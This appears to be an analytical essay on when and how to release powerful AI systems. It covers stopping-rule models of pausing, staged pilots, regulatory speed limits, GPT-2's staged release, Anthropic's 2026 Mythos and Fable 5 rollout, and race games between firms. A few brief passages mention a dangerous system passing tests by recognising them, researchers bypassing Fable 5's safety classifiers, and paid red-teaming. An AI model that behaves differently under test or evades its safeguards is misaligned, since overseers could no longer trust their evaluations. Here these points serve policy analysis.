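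In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system becomes available, then at 25% a year for one year. In one of these scenarios, it then falls at 5% a year for five years and at 2% a year after that. In that scenario, if the system is available today, the best pause is 3.6 months from an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years from 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years from 80%. At an initial risk of 1%, launching immediately is best.

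These figures follow from the simple stopping rule. With *m* at 2.5%, the release threshold is about 2% when the risk is falling at 70% a year, 8% when it is falling at 25%, and 33% when it is falling at 5%. A risk that starts at 50% reaches 26% after 1.3 years. Waiting is worthwhile until then because the risk is still far above the 8% threshold. Once the decline slows to 5% a year, the threshold rises to 33%, which is already above the remaining risk, so further waiting is not worthwhile.

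All these pauses end exactly when progress slows, and Bostrom chose those dates. The model supports pausing while progress is rapid, but it provides no evidence that this period will last 1.3 years rather than five. A real decision-maker would have to watch for the slowdown. Anthropic's 2026 pause in general releases comes at this stage in a system's life, since the company already has the models and their safeguards can still improve.

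Bostrom also considers speeding up development to reach this productive stage sooner, then pausing before launch, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the initial risk is 50%, the system is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime. If developers could build the system immediately, he would have them do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Developing the system at the normal pace and then pausing for the same time would lower the risk to 20%, but five more years of deaths would outweigh the difference.

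The best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is while people wait. If other medicine cut everyone's death rate to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. If systems just short of superintelligence doubled the death rate, for example by spreading biological weapons, the best pause would still be 1.3 years starting from a 50% risk, but starting from a 20% risk it would drop from 1.3 years to under seven months.

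### Letting test results decide

A fixed release date is a poor plan if new evidence will arrive during the pause. In Bostrom's next model, the system's initial risk is one of seven equally likely values between 1% and 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work cuts its risk by another 20%, and the probability that it fails a test equals its current risk.

By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%. The decider can launch quickly after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures. In the scenario above, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, 2.7 years if it was 20% and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

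Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait, and it can lower or raise the average risk at launch. In this scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to just over five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where the risk falls faster in the later years, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both scenarios the decider does better with tests than with the best fixed date, because systems that turn out to be fairly safe no longer have to wait long.

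The tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also work only if dangerous systems fail them more often, and a dangerous system that can recognise a test might not.

### People who have less time to wait

An average death rate leaves out large differences between people. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and often have less time to wait for a safer one. In the table of waits, with *g* at 20%, a person with a 10% yearly chance of dying should want a release after two years, while someone with a 1% chance should want to wait twelve.

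Bostrom argues that the best wait is shorter on a *prioritarian* view, which holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

This argument depends on what makes a person badly off. If people are worse off when they have fewer years left, the old get extra weight and the wait becomes shorter. If they are worse off when they have lived for less time, the young get extra weight, which supports a longer wait. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it.

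It would be best to wait much longer if a life were complete at about 70 and further years added little. The young would then lose years that matter if the launch failed, and the old would gain almost nothing if it succeeded. Bostrom thinks the idea of a complete life appeals to people because of the poor health and loneliness of old age today, which the technology might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

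Bostrom's calculation also assumes that everyone shares in the longer lives, which some readers doubted. Suppose only a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives with nothing to gain. Giving priority to the worse off could justify that launch only if the worse off were among those who gained.

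### When future people count

Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2003) started from impersonal values and reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the stars in our supercluster, a large group of galaxies, could support 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety should take priority over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

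If the future lasts a billion years, one year of delay loses a billionth of it. If waiting had no other downside, the stopping rule would give a best wait of 92 years, with *g* at 20% and an initial risk of 50%. This is surprisingly short for a view that gives so much weight to the future, because steady progress at 20% a year would by then have reduced the risk to about one in 200 million. In practice, progress would probably slow long before that, and other dangers would threaten humanity in the meantime.

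Bostrom also anticipated the later paper in the 2003 one, where he wrote that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed. He added that this depends on some of them living long enough to benefit. If none could, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster comparable to poverty and disease but not one that would outweigh every other concern.

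### Growth, risk and the value of life

In the 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones models how much extinction risk people should accept if AI makes them richer. People in the model choose how long to use advanced AI, and each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. They should continue until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the ratio of growth to risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six years of consumption.

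As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more dollars. How quickly this happens depends on γ, this time applied to consumption.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk would be 5. A year of life is already worth six years' consumption, which is more than that ratio, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever of these values of γ is right. When γ is 2 or more, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit, so even unlimited wealth would justify only a small risk.

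Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption, and they are directly comparable to the years extinction would take away. He finds that such gains can justify large risks even for a planner who gives the future considerable weight. Bostrom's high thresholds therefore come mainly from the promise of longer lives. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no medical breakthrough should be much more cautious.

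Jones's simple model can recommend accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction even when it counts future generations, while *Astronomical Waste* recommends almost any delay to avoid such a risk. The recommendations differ because they rest on different comparisons. In Jones's model, growth comes only from using the AI, and waiting doesn't make it safer, so people who don't use it lose the benefit permanently. In *Astronomical Waste*, people who wait get the benefit later.

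### Objections to counting only existing people

When Bostrom posted his 2026 paper online, most of the criticism concerned its values. Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want more than a long and healthy life. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours haste. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and he left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis he had not yet written.

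The paper does not count people's wish that humanity should continue, a serious omission in a paper about accepting a risk of extinction. People alive now have this wish, so even a person-affecting view has reason to count it.

Oliver Habryka compared the person-affecting stance to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others die as a result. He also argued that, under it, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. By the calculation that yields the 97% limit, a 3% chance of success would have been enough to justify the gamble. Bostrom answered that he does not hold this view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks the parts are worth studying separately. He added that governments behave more as though they care about their current citizens than as though they care equally about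 everyone who might ever live.

Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. His point is strong, because even a small concern for the future changes the result. One reader used Bostrom's formula to find out what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait would increase from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. (The same reader found an error in one of Bostrom's tables. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

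The reader who recalculated the waits also tested the 97% limit by changing who would die. Bostrom's calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the survivors get 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have descendants, so anyone who cares about the future at all should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery would leave its survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't explain why a 97% risk of extinction would be any better for the people who face it.

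Other critics disputed the list of possible outcomes. One argued that a launch could leave many people in permanent servitude, which would be worse than death. If a failure were as bad for people as a success would be good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%. Others asked why people couldn't extend their lives more safely with anti-ageing medicine, for example, or preserve their brains after death in the hope that later technology could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone chooses preservation and that progress against ageing has been slow. If either worked, death would no longer stop people from benefiting from a later launch, and *m* would be much smaller.

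### Which conclusions depend on the values

Applying the simple stopping rule to Bostrom's phased scenario shows where the two views differ. In this scenario, the system already exists and the initial risk is again 50%.

| | Only existing people count (m = 2.5%) | Humanity's survival counts (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best pause | 1.3 years | 78 years |
| Risk at release | 26% | 4.7% |

A person who counts only existing people and a person who cares mainly about humanity's survival both have reason to hold the system during the 1.3 years of rapid progress. Once the risk starts to fall at only 5% a year, the first should release the system, while the second should wait for most of a century. The advice to be "slow to berth" therefore applies under both views, but the pause should be brief only under the first.

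The advice to be "swift to harbor" also fails when *m* is 0.1%. Suppose the system is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the developers will pause for 1.3 years once they have it. Skipping the five years raises the chance of a good outcome from 68% to 72% if only existing people count, but lowers it from 79% to 74% if *m* is 0.1%.

At low risks, the views differ on whether to pause at all. If the initial risk is 1%, launching immediately is best in Bostrom's model, but with *m* at 0.1% it is still worth waiting the full 1.3 years.

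Faster safety work and a policy that responds to test results are good on either view of how much future generations matter. If the risk kept falling at 200% a year, switching views would lengthen the best wait by only about a year and a half. So people who disagree about future generations should first ask how quickly the system is becoming safer.

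## Releasing in stages

The company can choose a *staged release* instead of releasing the system to everyone at once or holding it back completely. It would first give the system to a limited group, or offer it at a limited scale, and widen access as evidence comes in.

Whether a staged release is a good idea depends on where the evidence comes from. Some evidence comes from *learning by waiting*, which can happen even if nobody is using the system, as in the company's six-month review. Other evidence comes only from *learning by use*, because it depends on what people try to do with the system or on faults too rare to show up in a laboratory. Holding the system back longer won't produce this second kind of evidence. A full release would, but it would expose everybody to the danger. A partial release exposes far fewer people, and the company may learn nearly as much from it.

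### A two-month pilot

Suppose the company can offer the system to 5% of its users for two months, and that this will reveal whether it is safe. If it is, the pilot users get 0.1 units of benefit during the pilot and everyone gets 118 units afterwards. If it isn't, and the harm is proportional to the number of users, the company loses 5% of 200, or 10 units, and goes no further. On average, the pilot is worth

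0.95 × 118.1 − 0.05 × 10 = 111.7 units.

This is more than the six-month hold (108.3) or an immediate full release (104).

The pilot is better than the hold because it gives the answer four months sooner. The 0.1 units that pilot users get hardly matter. A two-month laboratory review that gave the same answer would be worth 112.1 units, slightly more than the pilot, because it would harm nobody. So the company should run a pilot only if use will reveal something that laboratory tests would miss or take much longer to find.

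Now suppose that a single copy of an unsafe system can cause the whole loss, for example by helping one user to make a biological weapon. Limiting the system to 5% of users no longer limits the harm, and the pilot is worth

0.95 × 118.1 − 0.05 × 200 = 102.2 units.

That makes it the worst of the three choices, because the company takes the same risk as with a full release and most users wait two months for no benefit.

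Many systems fall somewhere in between. The pilot is better than the hold if an unsafe system would do less than about 78 units of harm during the pilot. Between 78 and 164 units, the pilot is worse than the hold but still better than a full release.

### When a pilot is worth running

Before staging a release, the company should ask whether the harm grows with the number of users, whether it will appear early, and whether the company can withdraw access.

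The number of self-driving car crashes grows roughly in proportion to the miles driven, so Waymo's city-by-city expansion limits the harm from a fault in its software. Other harms grow much faster than use. A trading program might be harmless with a few users but cause a market crash if every bank ran it. A small pilot of that program would be safe, but it wouldn't show whether widespread use would cause a market crash.

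The harm also has to appear while the pilot is still small. If the 5% pilot took longer than about 5.8 months to show whether the system is safe, the six-month hold would be better. If the pilot instead lasts two months but exposes an unsafe system only some of the time, and the company releases the system when nothing goes wrong, the pilot has to expose at least 64% of unsafe systems to be better than the hold. About 1,030 users would be enough to reach that rate if an unsafe system harmed one user in 1,000 during the pilot. If it harmed one in a million, the pilot would need more than a million users.

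Who takes part in a pilot matters as well as how many people do. A company that admits only trustworthy users makes its pilot safer, but it learns little about how criminals would use the system.

If a pilot misses some unsafe systems, a further stage may be worthwhile. Suppose each stage catches 80% of the unsafe systems that reach it. With the two-month pilot alone, the company gets 109.8 units on average. Adding a month at 25% of users raises this to 110.3. Adding another month at 50% lowers it to 110.0, because so few unsafe systems remain by then that catching them isn't worth the delay.

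The right size for a pilot depends on the stakes. If an unsafe system would lose 2,000 units instead of 200, the 5% pilot would be worth 107.2 units, slightly less than the hold. A pilot with 1% of users would be worth 111.1 units if it could still show clearly whether the system is safe.

### Hosted access and downloadable weights

An AI developer can switch off a model hosted on its own servers, but this does not undo what users have already done with it. A criminal who used the model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw. Users can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation, so some of its abilities can spread even if its weights never leave the company.

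The developer cannot recall published weights, and users can pass on copies or remove the safeguards by training the model further. A pilot that gives 5% of users the weights may therefore become a full release without the developer's consent. Suppose any leak would let an unsafe system cause the full 200 units of harm. The company's pilot would still be better than the hold if the chance of a leak were below 36%. It may be possible to keep the chance that low with a few carefully chosen partners, but not with thousands of anonymous users.

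A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can host the model first and learn from how people use it while there is still time to decide against publication. The developer should not treat a hosted period without incidents as proof that publication is safe, because its own safeguards were in place during that period.

Easy withdrawal can also make a pilot unnecessary. When the company could limit the harm to 20 units, releasing at once was worth 113, more than the pilot is worth. Staging is most useful when the company can confine the system to the pilot users but cannot detect and stop the harm quickly enough to risk a full release.

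### How quickly to widen access

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that can spread through every industry. Its quality grows faster than the old technology's, but it may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back and will keep suffering damage. In the model, society should begin with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add the others as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe, slowly at first and then faster.

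In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the chance falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The new one should take about 40 years to reach every industry if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

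In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly. The damage from a disaster is proportional to the technology's quality, so a faster-growing technology is also more dangerous. Most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

These long waits depend heavily on the numbers assumed in the example. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the first users would gain almost nothing. By the model's formula, no industry should adopt it for about 18 years at the lower growth rate or 9 years at the higher one. The faster-growing technology should start to spread sooner, although it takes longer to reach everyone. The model also discounts the future at 4% a year, and the best level of adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. The example's growth rate of 3.8% is close to that limit.

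Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however many industries use the technology. In their model, adopting the technology gradually limits the damage but doesn't produce any evidence. They acknowledge that early adoption might in practice help people learn.

### When use produces the evidence

The economist Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, society chooses what share of people will use AI now and decides one period later whether to expand its use. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people using it.

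Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society could learn nothing from using AI, it should use it only when the chance of harm is below 25%. The table shows the best share of people to start with when society can learn from use.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If society can stop using it later | If it cannot |
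|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 20% | Everyone | 69% |
| 25% | Everyone | 50% |
| 28% | Everyone | 42% |
| 35% | Everyone | Nobody |
| 45% | Nobody | Nobody |

(Gans's manuscript misprints some of its formulas, so these figures come from its equations for total welfare.)

If society can stop later, it should give AI to everyone or to no one, because each extra user adds the same expected cost or benefit and the same chance of discovering the harm. It should accept a risk of up to 39%, since a bad first period would show that AI is harmful. If society cannot stop later, the possibility of learning makes an optimist more cautious and some pessimists bolder. When the risk is 20%, society should start with 69% of people, though it would include everyone if it could learn nothing. When the risk is 28%, it should start with 42%, though without learning it would include no one.

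The results change if evidence comes from laboratories instead, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Early use then provides no useful evidence, and if society cannot reverse adoption, the prospect of learning is a reason to delay. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, which behave in ordinary life much as they do in the laboratory, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. For instance, a laboratory study might find that AI makes students' work harder to assess but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years.

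So these models differ mostly over a fact that a decision-maker can investigate. A company mainly worried about a fault in the system itself may be able to find it in a laboratory, but it probably can't find out there how millions of people will change their habits.

### How large the trial should be, and who should decide

A developer may not choose the trial size that is best for society. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem with a model in which a trial on μ people has a probability of (μ/κ)^α of producing useful information. Here κ is the number of people needed to be certain of an answer, and α is between 0 and 1, so each additional person adds less than the one before. The best trial size is

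μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. *N* is the population, and Λ is the expected benefit of having the information, per member of the population, divided by the expected net harm from each person in the trial.

Suppose α is 0.5 and only a trial on the whole population would be certain to give an answer. The trial should then cover 25% of people if Λ is 1, but only 6.25% if Λ is 0.5. Doubling the expected harm from each participant therefore cuts the best trial size to a quarter.

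Developers want larger trials than society does. They get the revenue from every user but bear only a small part of the harm to everyone else, and the model assumes that they are at least as optimistic about that harm as the rest of society.

The usual economic remedy is to tax a developer for the harm it causes. If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, charging for the harm after it happened would work. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much, and a developer with limited money ignores any damages it could never pay. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, but it would have to adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs to get the size of the trial right. The developer could then lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was.

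Guerreiro and colleagues find that a simpler rule works better. The regulator either approves the system at once or sets a maximum size for a trial, then approves the system or orders it withdrawn after the trial. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because in the model every developer wants a trial at least as large as the regulator allows. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a similar scheme, called a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new financial products on a limited group of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea.

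The rule relies on two strong assumptions: that the regulator correctly estimates the harm and the value of a trial, and that ending a trial prevents all later harm. Under the second assumption, the regulator should require a trial only if releasing the system would do more harm than good on average, so a system like the company's would be released to everyone without a trial. If a trial could cause lasting harm, the regulator would need a stricter rule.

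### A speed limit on technology

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Both waiting and scaling up bring evidence about whether the technology is harmful. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because others will bear much of the harm.

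They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the firm may scale up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own evidence, then raises the cap or leaves it unchanged as more evidence comes in. The company's pilot would be a simple speed limit, with a cap of 5% for two months and then either full release or no further growth.

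The first of Koh and Sanguanmoo's two theorems is about the worst case, since the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how much risk it likes. They prove that no policy in their model, including any tax, guarantees society a better result than the cap across all these possibilities. A firm that likes risk will usually go right up to the cap. If it stops short, it has learned something that makes going further too risky even for the firm, and therefore for society. This way, the regulator benefits from the firm's private knowledge without having to ask for it.

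The other theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. Some policies start with the same guarantee as the adaptive speed limit but later give the regulator a reason to rewrite them. A firm that expects this may change its behaviour to influence the new rules. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

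Both theorems assume that the firm's payoff rises and falls with society's. A firm in the model loses money if its technology proves harmful, although it may lose less than society does. The theorems don't cover a company that would profit from a harmful product, and such a company might have no reason to stop below the cap. The guarantee is also for the worst case, so another policy could do better on average. The regulator still has to estimate the benefits and harms to set the cap.

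Slow scaling can also give people time to repair a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology may become safe over time, as long as repair is no easier at a larger scale. This adds to the case for starting small, because a developer may be able to fix a fault that affects a thousand users before it affects a billion.

### Pilots by the users of a technology

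Organisations that buy AI face a similar choice. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting for better AI. In this model, a pilot teaches the buyer how to use AI, which makes a later deployment more valuable, but it doesn't reveal whether AI is safe.

Suppose deployment will cost 100 next year and, without a pilot, will yield either 80 or 160 with equal chances. A firm that waits will deploy only in the better case, so waiting is worth 30 on average. If a pilot would raise both yields by half, to 120 and 240, the firm would deploy in either case and gain 80 on average, before paying for the pilot. The pilot is worth running if it costs less than the difference, which is 50. Greater uncertainty about the future of AI can make both waiting and piloting more attractive, so uncertainty alone is not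 a reason to prefer a pilot.

Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Tewari finds that faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment, but the mechanism is different. A firm that installs today's AI may find it expensive to switch to next year's. The model includes only the firm's own gains and costs, so it doesn't show that a pilot is safe for anyone else.

### GPT-2: starting with weaker versions

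OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent text, in stages during 2019. In February it published the weights of a small version but withheld the largest, saying that people might use it to produce spam or fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November.

OpenAI could not withdraw weights after publishing them, so it released less capable versions first instead of limiting how many people could use them. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the generated text and how well software could detect it. When OpenAI released the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

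This kind of staging works if each version is a good guide to the next. That was plausible for GPT-2, because the versions differed mainly in size. Staging is less reliable when a larger model can do something the smaller one could not, because releasing the smaller model can't show how people would misuse the new ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic staged a much more dangerous release in 2026. Its Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. In early April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later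 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

Anthropic and its partners used the two months partly to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by 22 May. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed only 75. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

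Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some repairs go unannounced, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle, with some asking the company to slow down. Organisations repairing their own code often did better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Still, the general release came only 18 days after the count of 75. Two months was too short if the restricted stage was meant to get open-source software repaired before powerful models became widely available.

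The company also used the time to build safeguards. In May it had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. For Fable 5 it built *classifiers*, separate AI systems that flag risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. A weaker model then answers the flagged requests. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and admits that some of the flagged requests are harmless. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that existing Mythos Preview users could move to Claude Mythos 5, for which the company lifted some safeguards. So Anthropic still limited access to the most dangerous abilities after the general release.

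Anthropic could learn little about misuse from the restricted stage, because it had chosen partners who were unlikely to attempt any. To learn more, it paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. In over 1,000 hours they found no method that defeated the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both new models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone,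 which it could do because it had kept the weights.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that during the suspension the company trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. It also reports that the company found in tests that several weaker models, already available to the public, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, the suspension prevented little harm from this particular method, while every user lost access for 19 days.

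## When others may release first

A hold prevents harm only if nobody else causes the same harm in the meantime. So far, the company in the example has had no rivals. Suppose now that a rival has built a system with the same flaw, if there is one, and will release it during the six-month hold with probability *q*. The loss of 200 units can happen only once, whoever causes it, and holding a safe system still costs the company 6 units. The hold is then worth

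0.95 × 114 − 0.05 × 200 × q = 108.3 − 10q.

Releasing now is still worth 104, so holding is better only if *q* is below 43%. If the rival is equally likely to release at any time, this means it would take more than about eleven months on average to release. If the company could finish its review in two months, holding would be better for any *q* below 81%, and the rival would have less time to act.

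The 43% limit depends on the two systems sharing a flaw. If the rival's system had a separate flaw, and both losses could happen, the rival would do the same harm whatever the company did. Holding would then keep its advantage of 4.3 units at any *q*.

The limit also assumes that the rival's release doesn't reduce the delay cost. That makes sense if the company counts only its own sales. But if it cares about all users, and they can get the same benefit from the rival's system, the rival's release removes the delay cost as well as much of the reason to hold. If the rival released at the start of the hold, holding would be worth 104, the same as releasing, so holding would not be worse at any value of *q*. People who argue that someone else will release the system anyway tend to count the harm that a hold fails to prevent but forget that the rival's users also get the benefits.

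Anthropic used a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. That is true when *q* is close to 100%. Nine months later, Anthropic announced a pause in general releases, which would make sense if its estimate of *q* was lower or if the pause was short enough that rivals wouldn't matter much.

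### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Suppose the rival faces the same choice with the same numbers. The table shows what the company gets on average.

| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds** | 108.3 | 98.3 |
| **Company releases** | 104 | 104 |

Both companies do better if both hold than if both release, and each would rather hold if its rival holds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. People often call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by releasing whatever the other does, and both end up worse off. Here, the only reason to release is fear that the other company will, and each should hold if it is at least 57% confident that the other will hold.

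The choice becomes a prisoner's dilemma if releasing first brings a private gain of more than 4.3 units. Suppose a company that releases alone takes 10 units of business from the other. Releasing alone is then worth 114, and holding while the rival releases is worth 88.3. Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 104 each, when they would have got 108.3 each if both had held.

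A gain of 4.3 units is more than four months of the system's full benefit, so it matters a great deal how long a lead lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments are giving up safety rules for leads that soon disappear, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Short leads weaken the case for rushing to get ahead, but they are a poor argument for holding alone, because rivals who catch up quickly also raise *q*.

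A third possibility is worse for everyone else. If most of the harm would fall on outsiders and the company counted less than 57% of it, the company would release even if its rival held. A rival with the same attitude would be content with that, so the two would have no reason to negotiate a joint hold. The public would need a regulator or a court to make them count the rest of the harm.

### What would make both companies hold

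In the assurance game, a believable promise to hold as long as the other side holds is enough to get both companies to hold. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company would break that promise unless it faced a penalty, such as a fine, of more than 5.7 units. The penalty would have to exceed 15.7 units to make the company hold even when it expected its rival to release. A regulator that could stop both from releasing for six months would not need either company to trust the other.

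AI company leaders have described their position as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These were interview answers and did not commit either company to pausing.

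*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where another step would be a mistake even if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. But competition can still take both firms well past the point where a firm without a serious rival would stop. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm without a serious rival stops when the hazard rate of disaster reaches about 0.43, while two competing firms can continue until it reaches 0.8.

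If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may keep going until a disaster occurs. Learning sooner usually helps, but it can make things worse when the firms only partly trust each other. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Very fast detection solves this problem because a firm that stops first is then exposed only briefly.

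In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances in the background at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. They assume that disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. A firm that keeps to the speed of safety research loses (1 − g)α in profit growth if it does so alone, but only (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival does the same.

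If the hazard rate from racing is below the first of these two costs, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between the two costs, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the company's table. Above the second, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two costs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to 0.9 of the firms' top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At a constant hazard rate of 0.3, firms that couldn't have avoided racing before that change would each gain by slowing down after it.

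Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can build a stronger model internally and its rival learns of it only on deployment, the firm gains a lead before the rival can respond. With the paper's discount rate and the original speed of safety research, pacing can survive a detection lag about seven times as long at a hazard rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. An inspector who could check internal models would shorten this lag. Such verification matters most when the danger is moderate, because pacing can then survive only a shorter lag.

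### Does a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

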